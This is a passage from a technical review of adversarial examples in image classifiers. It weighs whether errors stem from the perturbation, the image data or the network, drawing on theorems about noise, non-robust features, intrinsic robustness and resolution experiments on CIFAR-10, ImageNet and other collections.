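Geometry explains why an attack can change a prediction when much longer random noise usually does not. Suppose that an image with n values has a margin of ε and that the decision boundary near it is flat. An attack moves the image straight towards the boundary, while random noise is spread over all n directions and typically has only about 1/√n of its length in the direction that matters. For a CIFAR-10 image, 1/√n is about 1/55. Noise ten times as long as the margin therefore typically moves the image by less than a fifth of the margin, and is as likely to move it away from the boundary as towards it.

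Sutton and colleagues prove a limit on how often noise succeeds in this situation. If the noise comes from a ball of radius δ around the image, with δ at least as large as ε, then

P(label changes) ≤ ½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

With n = 3,072 and δ = 10ε, the limit is about one in ten million per draw. At that rate, 2,000 draws would break at most about 1 image in 5,000. They actually broke 40.6% of images, so the flat-boundary model with the measured attack size as the margin can't be exactly right. One likely reason is that the one-step attack overestimated the margins. If an image's true margin were 60% of its attack size, about one draw in 2,000 would cross a flat boundary. Curved boundaries could also contribute. The data do fit the prediction that noise becomes less effective as images get larger, since noise broke far fewer ImageNet photographs than CIFAR-10 images, which have 49 times fewer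 values.

A second model extends the argument from one image to whole classes. Each class fills a ball of radius 1, the centres of the two balls are 2ε apart, and the boundary is the flat surface halfway between them. The balls overlap if ε is small, but in high dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any plane through its centre, so most points are about ε from the boundary and on the correct side. As the dimension n grows, the classifier becomes almost always right, and an attack slightly longer than ε works on almost every point, while noise of any fixed size almost never works. One gradient computation finds the best direction, and a perturbation that pushes one point well past the boundary also works on most other points of that class.

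This is probably the best theoretical argument for attributing the error to the perturbation, because the points in the model have no content that could be cluttered, ambiguous or rich in texture. The classifier is accurate and resistant to noise but still vulnerable to attack, so complex images are not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. The model can't show whether they increase it.

The same theory limits what researchers can infer from a noise test. Sutton and colleagues also analyse two half-balls with a gap between their flat faces. When the gap is zero, the probability that noise changes a label no longer shrinks towards zero as n grows. A small margin is therefore enough to make the vulnerability hard to detect by random sampling, and an image that keeps its label in thousands of noisy copies may still be very close to the boundary. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, adding noise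 during training did little to protect the networks from attacks and greatly reduced their accuracy.

### Correlating the outputs

The noise comparison shows that the direction of the perturbation matters, but not what the perturbation does inside the network. It might hide the evidence for the true label or add evidence for another one. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to compare how much the image and the perturbation each contribute to the output. The comparison uses the network's logits, the raw scores for each label before the network converts them into probabilities. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 logits, one for each label.

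The method has four steps:

1. Feed the image a to the network alone and record its logits, L_a.
2. Feed the perturbation b to the network alone, as if it were an image, and record L_b.
3. Feed in the sum, c = a + b, and record L_c.
4. Compute the Pearson correlation of L_a with L_c, and of L_b with L_c.

The Pearson correlation is 1 when two lists of numbers rise and fall together in exact proportion, and 0 when they have no linear relationship. If L_c, the output for the sum, correlates much more with L_b, the output for the perturbation, than with L_a, the output for the image, Zhang, Benz and colleagues call the perturbation dominant.

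They first tried this on pairs of ordinary photographs. In one example, the correlations were 0.19 for the first photograph and 0.88 for the second, and the network gave the sum the same label as the second, "wood rabbit". They repeated the test on 1,000 random pairs with the VGG-19 network. In 445 pairs, the sum kept the label of one of the two photographs, and the higher correlation identified that photograph 96% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. In the other 555, the sum received a label that neither photograph had, and the two correlations were closer together (0.63 and 0.33 on average, compared with 0.74 and 0.27 in the 445 pairs). The test therefore validates the method only for pairs in which the sum kept one photograph's label, which were a minority.

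Random noise was the baseline. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 (pixel values ranged from 0 to 1), the logits for the original image and the noisy image still had a correlation of 0.91. The logits for the noise alone had little relation to those for the noisy image.

### Universal and image-specific perturbations

A universal perturbation designed to produce the label "sea lion" reversed this pattern. The logits of the image plus the perturbation followed those of the perturbation, and their correlation with the image's logits was close to zero. The image influenced the output about as much as random noise does when added to a photograph. An untargeted universal perturbation also dominated the image, though less strongly. Zhang, Benz and colleagues conclude that universal perturbations contain features of their own and that the images act as noise.

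If the image is only background, an attacker should be able to compute a universal perturbation from unrelated photographs. Perturbations were computed from ImageNet photographs and from three other collections, for eight target labels each, under an L-infinity budget of 10/255. On the GoogleNet network, those from each collection produced the target label on 58.9% to 60.0% of ImageNet test images. White images and pure Gaussian noise worked less well as backgrounds. The perturbation apparently has to work despite the structure in real photographs, so "noise" only approximately describes the image's role.

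The features in a universal perturbation also depend heavily on the network. Zhang, Benz and colleagues computed a perturbation on VGG-16 that made it classify 82.9% of images as "sea lion". The same perturbation produced that label on 13.7% of images with the closely related VGG-19 and on 0.01% with ResNet-152. ResNet-152 misclassified 36.7% of the attacked images, but that figure includes errors it makes without the perturbation. So even when the image hardly matters, the perturbation causes the intended error only in combination with a particular model.

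Image-specific perturbations gave different results. When Zhang, Benz and colleagues used projected gradient descent to attack a single image, the perturbed image's logits correlated only weakly with those of the perturbation. They correlated more strongly with the original image's logits, even though the network now gave the wrong label. The perturbation changed the logits more than Gaussian noise did, but on its own it did not resemble the target class. The researchers explain that such a perturbation forms features only in combination with the image it was made for. This agrees with Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' finding that a transplanted perturbation had a weak effect.

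The view that the perturbation causes the error is therefore much stronger for universal attacks than for image-specific ones, which are more common. In an image-specific attack, the perturbation is still necessary for the error, but the correlation method gives no reason to call it the dominant part of the input.

The method warrants caution for two reasons. Zhang, Benz and colleagues show these comparisons for one photograph on VGG-19 in their main text, with further images and networks in a supplement. They also acknowledge that the method assumes its two inputs are independent, which image-specific perturbations violate because the attacker computes them from the image.

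A further problem is that a network's output for the sum of two inputs need not equal the sum of its outputs for each. For example, a unit might output zero until its input exceeds 1 and then output the excess. Inputs of 0.8 and 0.4 each give an output of 0, but their sum gives 0.2. Testing the inputs separately would suggest that neither contributes anything. An image-specific perturbation could work in the same way, by pushing many units past thresholds that the image alone nearly reaches.

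The correlation also takes all the logits into account, while the label depends only on the highest. Suppose 1,000 logits have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the highest is 8. Raising one other logit from 0 to 10 changes the label, but the new list still has a correlation of about 0.95 with the original, higher than the 0.91 for harmless noise. A high correlation with the image therefore can't show that the image caused the error.

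### Learning from perturbed images

Another way to find out what an image-specific perturbation contains is to train a new network on it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) chose a label for each training image regardless of what it showed, computed a small perturbation that made a standard network output that label, and relabelled the perturbed image to match. A photograph of a cat perturbed towards "deer" was labelled "deer", although a person would still see a cat. They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unmodified images with their true labels.

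| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a fixed label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most informative. Under a fixed scheme, every cat might be labeled "deer" and every dog "frog". A network that learned from the visible animals would label clean cats "deer" and get nearly everything wrong. The new network was right 43.7% of the time on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in clean images of the target class and help identify it.

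Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, meaning its value tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation for each image. For example, a faint stripe pattern might have a strength of +0.01 in dogs and −0.01 in cats. It would separate the two classes perfectly, but an attacker who can change its strength by 0.03 can reverse its sign without visibly changing the image.

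The random-label result needs a discount. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the perturbations also contained faint traces of robust features, which the new network could have learned instead. He trained a linear classifier on the random-label images using only ten features that he could prove were robust, and it reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set. With fixed labels it reached 6.81%, which is below chance, so he found no leakage there and judged that result to be on firmer ground. (Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but Ilyas and colleagues' table gives 63.3% for CIFAR-10; 87.9% is their figure for Restricted ImageNet.)

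These results are compatible with the finding that an isolated image-specific perturbation does not look like its target class to the network. Ilyas and colleagues trained on whole perturbed images, and a network can learn a pattern from the sum of image and perturbation even if that pattern does not appear when the network receives the perturbation alone.

The experiment supports the perturbation view by showing that the perturbation adds evidence for the wrong label, and that this evidence is valid by the standards of the training data. It also weakens the view, since this evidence misleads the network only because the data contain such patterns and the network learned to use them. Ilyas and colleagues accordingly attribute adversarial vulnerability to the model's sensitivity to features that predict well, which puts much of the cause in the data set and the training method.

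They also tried to remove the non-robust features from the training images. They rebuilt each image to keep mainly the features used by a network trained on adversarial examples, and ordinary training on the rebuilt images gave a noticeably more robust network. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated this on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. At a budget of 3/255, the new network had 42.2% robust accuracy, compared with 3.7% for a standard one. The protection was much weaker at 8/255, where the new network had 2.0% robust accuracy, compared with 61.6% for a network trained directly on adversarial examples.

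### Perturbations with nothing to learn

Not every adversarial perturbation contains useful features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built attacks that fool one network and leave others alone. For a target network f, an image x with true label y, and a wrong label t, he minimised

L(f, x, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y)

where L is the loss and the fᵢ are ten other networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points. The first term pushes f towards the wrong label, and the second keeps the other ten on the true one.

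With an L-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, these perturbations succeeded against the target network 98.6% of the time, compared with 99.6% for ordinary projected gradient descent. Against a newly trained network, they succeeded 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the ordinary attack. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-label training experiment with them. The new network classified 2.5% of clean images correctly and gave the shifted label for 75.9%, so it had learned the visible content rather than the perturbations.

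The network he trained on images from his ordinary attack gave the true label to 23.7% of clean images and the shifted label to 40.4%, a less one-sided result than the original experiment might suggest. It had learned from the perturbations, but more from the images' visible content. With L2 perturbations, the true label was more common, at 33.2% compared with 27.3% for the shifted label.

Nakkiran also tested robustness on very simple images. They are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of them have the wrong label. A simple linear classifier can separate black from white even if an attacker changes every pixel value by 0.9. He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of them, including the mislabelled ones. A change of 0.01 was then enough to flip the network's prediction on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass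 through the training set, the network was robust. Since the images are so simple, the weakness must come from fitting the wrong labels.

In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept these results. They had meant that fixing flaws in models will not remove the vulnerability as long as useful non-robust features exist, not that all adversarial examples come from useful features or that the data set is the only cause. They add that Nakkiran's attacks support their explanation of transfer, because a new network learned nothing useful from perturbations that fooled no other network.

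### How common each kind is

That exchange left open which kind of perturbation ordinary attacks produce. Crawford and colleagues measured this in 2026. They first reproduced both training experiments on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 62.0% for random labels and 33.4% for fixed ones, and fell to 11.3% and 7.8% with perturbations that don't transfer. To classify individual attacks, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points. They measured how far a perturbation moved the copies' average output and divided this by the typical distance between clean images of the original and target classes. A score near 1 means the perturbation changes the copies' output as much as a real change of class would. A score near 0 means it exploits a flaw in one network, which they call an adversarial bug.

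On a standard ResNet-50, the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.10 fell steeply as the budget grew:

| L-infinity budget | Share scoring below 0.10 |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

At the smallest budget, most successful attacks exploited bugs. At 8/255, a common budget in research, almost all exploited patterns that the copies had also learned. These results cover only the perturbations that ordinary gradient attacks find, not all those within the budget, since Nakkiran produced non-transferring ones at 8/255 almost at will. For a network trained on adversarial examples, 36.6% of successful attacks still exploited bugs at 8/255, and the share fell to 3.5% only at 32/255.

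The two kinds also respond differently to ordinary image changes. Crawford and colleagues applied to attacked images the same random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts that they had used in training. Images from the ordinary attack kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. Those with perturbations designed not to transfer kept it 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% returned to the original label. Someone investigating a single error could use this as a rough test, provided the network's training included such changes.

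Bugs depend on how the network was trained. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its weights, cut the share of low-scoring attacks at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. It did not make the useful features harder to manipulate. The average L2 change needed stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. All these measurements come from ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on small photographs of house numbers, so the proportions may be quite different for large current models. The score also assumes that copies of a network learn similar boundaries, which Crawford and colleagues say may not hold for every architecture.

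Other researchers dispute what the non-robust features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are generally useful. *Natural Jammers* (2026) summarises the objection as a claim that these features are shortcuts, helpful only in supervised learning, where a network trains on labelled examples. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), however, extends the original claim to medical images.

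*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small, visible parts of objects, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose, rather than to meaningless artefacts. If so, the pattern in the perturbation and the content of the image are harder to separate than the stripe example suggests. *Natural Jammers* goes further by looking at unmodified images. It identifies test images on which robust models do better than standard ones, and argues that non-robust features already present in those images mislead the standard models.

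## The view that complex image data limit robustness

A network can learn non-robust features only if its training images contain them, so part of the cause lies in the data. A stronger claim is that some image data make robustness impossible. If the images in each class vary enough, most of them lie close to a point that the classifier labels differently, wherever it puts its decision boundaries. Better training could then change which adversarial examples exist, but could not eliminate them.

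### A limit that applies to every classifier

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) prove a result of this kind in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*. They treat an image with n values, each between 0 and 1, as a point in the n-dimensional unit cube. Each class is a probability distribution over the cube, and U is its peak density. U is 1 for a class that fills the cube evenly and at least 100 for a class that fits into a hundredth of it.

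The theorem covers any classifier that gives every point in the cube a label, and any class whose label covers at most half of the cube. (At most one class can cover more than half.) Take a random image from such a class. The probability that the classifier mislabels it, either as it is or after some perturbation with an L2 norm of at most ε, is at least

1 − U exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

The proof has four steps:

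1. The label of the class covers at most half of the cube, so the other labels cover at least half.
2. An isoperimetric inequality sets a minimum on how much a region gains when it grows by ε in every direction. If a region covers at least half of the cube, the points still outside it after this growth have a volume of at most exp(−πε²) / (2πε).
3. Only these remaining points are safe, because they have the right label and lie more than ε from any other label.
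4. The density of the class is at most U, so the probability that an image falls among the safe points is at most U times their volume. Subtracting this from 1 gives the result.

The second step works for a boundary of any shape, so the theorem applies to every classifier. Shafahi and colleagues prove this step by relating the cube to a space in which every coordinate follows a normal distribution. In that space, a region with a flat edge gains the least volume when expanded, and a distance of ε in the cube corresponds to at least √(2π)ε, or about 2.5ε. The safe volume is therefore at most the tail of a normal distribution beyond about 2.5ε standard deviations.

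The published theorem has exp(−2πε²) instead of exp(−πε²). The proof doesn't support the stronger version, because a formula in the appendix leaves out a factor of ½ in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues treat the published exponent as a typo and use −πε². A simple case confirms the correction. If a flat cut at right angles to the main diagonal halves a cube of 3,072 dimensions, the points more than 2 units beyond the cut make up about 2 × 10⁻¹² of the volume, roughly twice the limit given by the published formula.

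With the corrected exponent, the theorem guarantees that at least these shares of a class are vulnerable or already mislabelled:

| L2 budget ε | U = 1 | U = 10 | U = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.3% | 93.1% | No guarantee |
| 1.5 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 9.7% |
| 2 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% | 99.7% |

The published exponent would raise the 99.3% to 99.97%, but there would still be no guarantee for U = 10,000 at ε = 1. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 1, spread evenly over the image, changes each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by about 4.6 brightness levels, but each value in a 224 × 224 colour image by only about 0.7. Since n does not appear in the formula, the theorem seems to predict that larger images are easier to attack, but only if U stays the same as the images grow.

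The 99.3% includes errors that occur without any attack. A class with U = 1 fills the whole cube evenly, so a classifier that gives it at most half of the cube already mislabels at least half of its images. The 93.1% for U = 10 is more informative because ten such classes could each fill a separate tenth of the cube, and a perfect classifier would then exist. In that case, the attack would cause all of the errors in the 93.1%, even though the classifier had no flaw that training could fix.

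Real classes are much less spread out than this. Suppose the images in a class used only the darker half of the range for each of 3,072 values. The class would then fill at most 1 part in 2³⁰⁷² of the cube, and U would be at least 10⁹²⁴. The theorem would give no guarantee until ε reached about 26, which is equivalent to changing every value by roughly 120 brightness levels. Natural images are much more constrained than this, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. The theorem proves that robustness is impossible for some data sets, but not that photographs are among them.

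The theorem's other limits matter less for attribution. The formula also holds for L-infinity budgets, but it gives no guarantee at the common budget of 8/255, even for U = 1. Shafahi and colleagues point out that a classifier could escape the theorem by answering "don't know" for most of the cube, although an attacker could then make the classifier useless by pushing images into that region.

### Dimension and complexity in MNIST and CIFAR-10

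Networks that classify MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, are much easier to make robust than networks that classify larger photographs. Some researchers concluded that networks are vulnerable because their inputs have many dimensions. Shafahi and colleagues tested this by replacing each pixel of the 28 × 28 MNIST images with a b × b block of identical pixels, which raises the dimension without adding content.

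Enlarging images by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of copies provably leaves the limit on robustness essentially unchanged. If every classifier of the small images is vulnerable to perturbations of L2 norm ε on some share of the images, then every classifier of the enlarged images is vulnerable to perturbations of norm bε on the same share, and the reverse also holds. This is because a classifier of enlarged images can classify small ones if they are enlarged first, and a classifier of small images can classify enlarged ones if each block is averaged first. An enlarged image has b² times as many values, so a perturbation b times as long changes each value by the same amount on average.

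Ordinary networks instead became easier to attack as the MNIST images grew larger, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to weak training. After adversarial training, the networks came close to the predicted pattern. The accuracy curve doubled in width each time the image's side length doubled, from 28 × 28 to 56 × 56 to 112 × 112. The curves also fell suddenly at a certain budget, much as the guarantee for U = 10,000 jumps from nothing to 99.7% between ε = 1 and ε = 2. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) mentions another MNIST experiment with a similar sudden drop.

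Shafahi and colleagues then compared 56 × 56 MNIST images, which have 3,136 values, with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072. Both data sets have ten classes, but the CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. Since the dimensions are almost equal, they conclude that complexity is largely responsible for the difference. By complexity they mean a low U, which they did not measure for either data set but expect for CIFAR-10 because its neighbouring pixels are less alike than those of MNIST.

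Complexity in this sense is a property of a whole class, not of one image. A class of thousands of nearly identical photographs of the same thicket would have a huge U, and therefore low complexity, even though every photograph is busy and has high entropy. But a class with U close to 1 consists almost entirely of images that look like random noise. The theorem therefore cannot be used to predict whether a busy photograph is easier to attack than a plain one from the same class.

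MNIST and CIFAR-10 also differ in more than complexity. MNIST contains pale digits on a dark background, while CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs, and telling a 3 from an 8 is a different task from telling a cat from a dog. In *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021) separated the task from the images by averaging each digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph. They could then train one network to name the digit and another to name the object in the same kind of image.

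The researchers trained each of three network designs 20 times per task. To measure robustness, they attacked the networks with the fast gradient sign method at L-infinity budgets from 0 to 0.3, averaged the accuracy over this range, and divided it by the accuracy without an attack. Except for some networks at the very start of training, those that named the digit were more robust than those that named the object in the same images. The task must therefore explain this difference, and it may also explain part of the robustness gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10.

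Kunhardt and colleagues also found that digit networks trained on plain MNIST were more robust than those trained on blended images, which they interpret as an effect of image complexity. But blending also halves the brightness of the digit, so a perturbation of a given size is twice as large relative to the strokes. Blending the digits with a uniform grey image would show how much of the loss in robustness comes from the reduced brightness. Their networks also had no adversarial training, and the attack was weak, so the results describe ordinary networks and don't establish a limit set by the data.

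### The same photographs at several resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues avoided the problem of comparing different data sets by varying the resolution of images within each collection. They used three collections, VegSeed (photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes), Food-30 (dishes in 30 classes) and ResynthDB (AI-generated images labelled by the program that made them), each at 64 × 64, 128 × 128, 256 × 256 and 400 × 400 pixels. For each collection and resolution, they combined four network designs with no defence or one of three defences, which gave 192 networks.

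They first checked whether the classes are as spread out as the theorem needs. For each class, they fitted a box around all its images and computed

λ = −ln(volume of the box) / n

A higher λ means that the class is more localised, meaning it is confined to a smaller part of the cube for its number of dimensions. As image size increased from 32 × 32 to 96 × 96 pixels, the average λ rose from 0.80 to 2.91 for VegSeed, from 0.82 to 2.27 for Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 for ResynthDB.

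If a class lies inside the box, U is at least exp(λn), and the theorem gives a guarantee only if the mean squared change per value exceeds roughly λ/π. For Food-30 at 96 × 96 pixels, this threshold is about 0.72, out of a maximum possible change of 1. Successful attacks in these experiments needed less than 0.001. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for these classes, and it becomes even less informative as resolution rises.

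The increase in λ may be partly due to the method. The researchers needed more images than dimensions, so they expanded each class to at least 30,000 images by flipping, rotating, cropping and otherwise altering the originals. That gives about ten images per dimension at 32 × 32 pixels but just over one at 96 × 96, and a box fitted to so few images tends to be too small. Still, λ is well above zero even at the lowest resolution.

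Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised. Localisation does not guarantee robustness, because the classes must also be far enough apart. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues say this separation is generally impossible to check for real images.

If U determined robustness in practice, the more localised high-resolution classes should have been harder to attack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the smallest mean squared change per value needed to make a network misclassify 90% of the images it had initially classified correctly. The table gives this figure, in units of 10⁻⁵, for the most robust network at each resolution. It then gives the implied L2 norm at the lowest and highest resolutions.

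| Images | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 | L2 norm, 64 to 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 66.7 | 10.0 | 7.36 | 4.32 | 2.9 to 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 31.5 | 14.9 | 8.65 | 5.66 | 2.0 to 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 7.11 | 3.75 | 0.648 | 0.328 | 0.9 to 1.3 |

The change per value fell by a factor of about 15 for VegSeed, 6 for Food-30 and 22 for ResynthDB. For Food-30, this means a typical change to each value shrank from 4.5 brightness levels to 1.9. However, the L2 norm rose in all three collections, so the large images would be harder to attack with the same L2 budget at every resolution. The enlarged-MNIST result offers a fairer comparison. If extra pixels did not affect robustness, the change per value would stay constant and the L2 norm would grow by a factor of 6.25. The norm grew by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.6, so the networks became less robust in this sense.

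Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is geometry, the image data or the networks. The averaging argument from enlarged MNIST suggests that the networks are at least partly responsible. A classifier for 256 × 256 images could average each 4 × 4 block and pass the result to a network trained on 64 × 64 images. Averaging can't increase the mean squared change, so an attacker would need at least as large a mean squared change as against the 64 × 64 network alone. For Food-30, that network withstood about 3.6 times the mean squared change that broke the 256 × 256 network. Much of the loss of robustness at high resolution therefore seems avoidable, but avoiding it this way would usually mean more natural errors, because the low-resolution networks usually made more of them. The data could still limit the robustness of networks that rely on fine detail for accuracy.

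Fine detail also makes the experiment hard to interpret. Shrinking an image removes its finest texture, so the 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 versions show the same objects but differ in complexity as well as dimension. The researchers did not measure texture. Texture could explain the large fall for ResynthDB, because a network that identifies the program behind an image may depend on faint traces in the pixels. Further tests could separate the effects of texture and dimension by enlarging the 64 × 64 images back to 400 × 400, which would not restore the texture, or by blurring the 400 × 400 images, which would remove texture without changing the dimension.

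The networks built on CLIP provide a partial check, since they resize every image to 224 × 224 pixels. The 256 × 256 and 400 × 400 versions of an image should be almost identical after resizing. Yet without a defence, the mean squared change that caused 90% of Food-30 images to be misclassified fell from 1.11 × 10⁻⁶ at the lower resolution to 0.61 × 10⁻⁶ at the higher one, and for ResynthDB it fell by more than half. Extra texture probably explains little of this drop, because resizing removes most of that texture.

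The researchers also extended the theorem to targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the wrong label. If classes are spread out, most images are close to every other label, so in large images a targeted attack should need only a slightly larger change than an untargeted one. In Food-30, targeted attacks needed on average 3.6 times the mean squared change of untargeted ones at 64 × 64 pixels and 2.6 times at 400 × 400. In ResynthDB, the ratio rose slightly, from 3.5 to 3.9. The falling ratio in Food-30 matches the prediction, but the theorem can't explain it because the Food-30 classes violate its assumption about U.

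### Estimating how much robustness the data allow

*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method for estimating a limit from the images themselves, without relying on U. Real classifiers make natural errors, so the method assumes a classifier that is wrong on at least a share α of images, which form its error region. An attack can succeed on any other image within ε of this region. The classifier is most robust when the fewest images surround the region. The share of images then left outside the region and its surroundings is the intrinsic robustness, the highest robust accuracy that any classifier with that error rate could reach.

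Finding the best error region is hard, so researchers search among simple shapes, such as collections of boxes. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓₚ-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and colleagues (2021) search among regions with a single flat edge. A better search can only find a region with fewer images around it, so the true limit on robustness is at least as high as the estimate, apart from sampling error.

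Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, object that this method ignores the labels. When two classes form separate clouds of points, the best error region can be at the far end of one cloud, where the images are easiest to classify and no sensible classifier would make its errors. Real errors tend to fall on images that people also find ambiguous, so Zhang and Evans consider only error regions that contain enough such images.

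They measure ambiguity with CIFAR-10H, a set of labels that many people gave to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The label uncertainty of an image is

1 − (share of people who chose the official label) + (largest share who chose any other label)

If 70% of people say "cat", the official label, and 30% say "dog", the uncertainty is 0.6. It is 0 when everyone chooses the official label and 2 when everyone chooses the same different one. More than 80% of the test images have an uncertainty below 0.1. The images that leading robust models misclassified had an average uncertainty between 0.17 and 0.23, so Zhang and Evans required an average of at least 0.17.

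For an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and a natural error rate of at least 8%, the estimated limit on robust accuracy was about 90% without labels and 82% with them. The best trained model at the time reached 66%. Its 34 points of robust error can therefore be split roughly as follows:

| Source | Points of robust error |
|---|---|
| Natural errors | 8 |
| Other images unavoidably close to the error region | 2 |
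| Extra images affected because errors fall on ambiguous images | 8 |
| Gap between the estimated limit and the trained model | 16 |

Almost half of the robust error thus exceeds what the estimate attributes to the data. Mahloujifar and colleagues also found that trained models fall far short of the limit estimated without labels. The 8 points attributed to ambiguity are less certain because they depend heavily on the assumed error rate. With a minimum error rate of 5% and the same budget, the limits were 92.4% without labels and 91.0% with them, a difference of only 1.4 points. Since ambiguity is separate from complexity, neither figure measures how much complexity contributes.

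Zhang and Evans also let a robust CIFAR-10 model skip the 2% of images with an uncertainty above 0.7. Its accuracy rose from 89.7% to 90.3% without an attack and from 59.5% to 60.4% under attack. These figures imply that the model failed under attack on roughly 85% of the skipped images, compared with about 40% of all images. However, these ambiguous images were so rare that they made up only about 4% of the failures under attack.

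## The view that adversarial and natural errors share one cause

Estimates of intrinsic robustness start from the errors a classifier already makes and count the images close to them. Some researchers go further and argue that there is no need to choose between blaming the perturbation and blaming the image. They hold that almost every image already has errors around it, and that an attack is just an efficient way to find the nearest one. If so, random noise and unusual photographs should expose the same weakness.

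### The distance implied by errors in noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, make this argument for Gaussian noise, which changes every pixel value by a random amount from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Like Sutton and colleagues, they start with a flat decision boundary near the image, so that the error region is a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of the boundary. The part of the noise that points straight at the boundary has standard deviation σ however many pixels the image has. If the boundary is at distance d, the share of noisy copies that cross it is μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Solving for the distance gives

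d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is about 0.23 away.

The length of a typical noise vector is σ√n, which grows with the number of pixel values n. It is about 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 39 for a 224 × 224 colour image. A typical noisy copy is therefore 24 times as far from the original as the nearest error for the CIFAR-10 image, and 167 times as far for the larger image. A change of length 0.23, spread evenly over the larger image, would alter each pixel value by about 0.15 of a brightness level.

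Making the classifier better in noise moves the boundary back only slowly. For σ = 0.1, the formula gives:

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| One in a million | 0.48 |

If a classifier fails on one in a million noisy copies of an image, its nearest error is only about twice as far from the image as that of a classifier that fails on 1% of them.

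The same geometry can support opposite attributions. For the CIFAR-10 image with an error 0.23 away, a researcher running a matched control would add random noise of length 0.23, find that it almost never causes an error, and attribute the attack's error entirely to the adversarial pattern. Ford and colleagues look at noise 24 times as long, which does cause errors, and conclude that the attack found the near edge of a region that noise also reaches. The two sides disagree about which length of noise is the right comparison, and measurement can't settle that disagreement.

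### How closely trained networks follow the relation

A neural network's decision boundary is not flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on five networks. Three were trained on CIFAR-10, one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training and one with noisy images. The other two were trained on ImageNet, one with noise and one without. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. If the boundary were flat, the nearest error would be at a distance of 2.33σ.

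Most of the results lay close to that line. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, and its errors were farther away than the formula predicts. Each plotted point is the median of 50 images, so individual images may fit much less well.

One CIFAR-10 image illustrates the relation. With σ = 0.05, the network misclassified about 1.7% of noisy copies, which implies an error at a distance of 0.11 from the original. The attack found one at 0.12. Ford and colleagues also averaged many of the misclassified noisy copies. A single copy is typically 2.8 away from the original, but the average was only 0.33 away and the network still misclassified it. Averaging cancels whatever differs between the copies, so these errors must have shared a direction.

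A photograph of a panda fits the assumption of a flat boundary less well. Noise with σ = 0.08 made the ImageNet network label it "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. With a flat boundary, the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.25, and a targeted attack found one at 0.19. But an untargeted attack found the label "indri" (a kind of lemur) at a distance of only 0.024. If a flat boundary were that close, the network would label about 38% of the noisy copies "indri". If it did not, the attack had found a narrow or curved piece of the error region that noise mostly misses.

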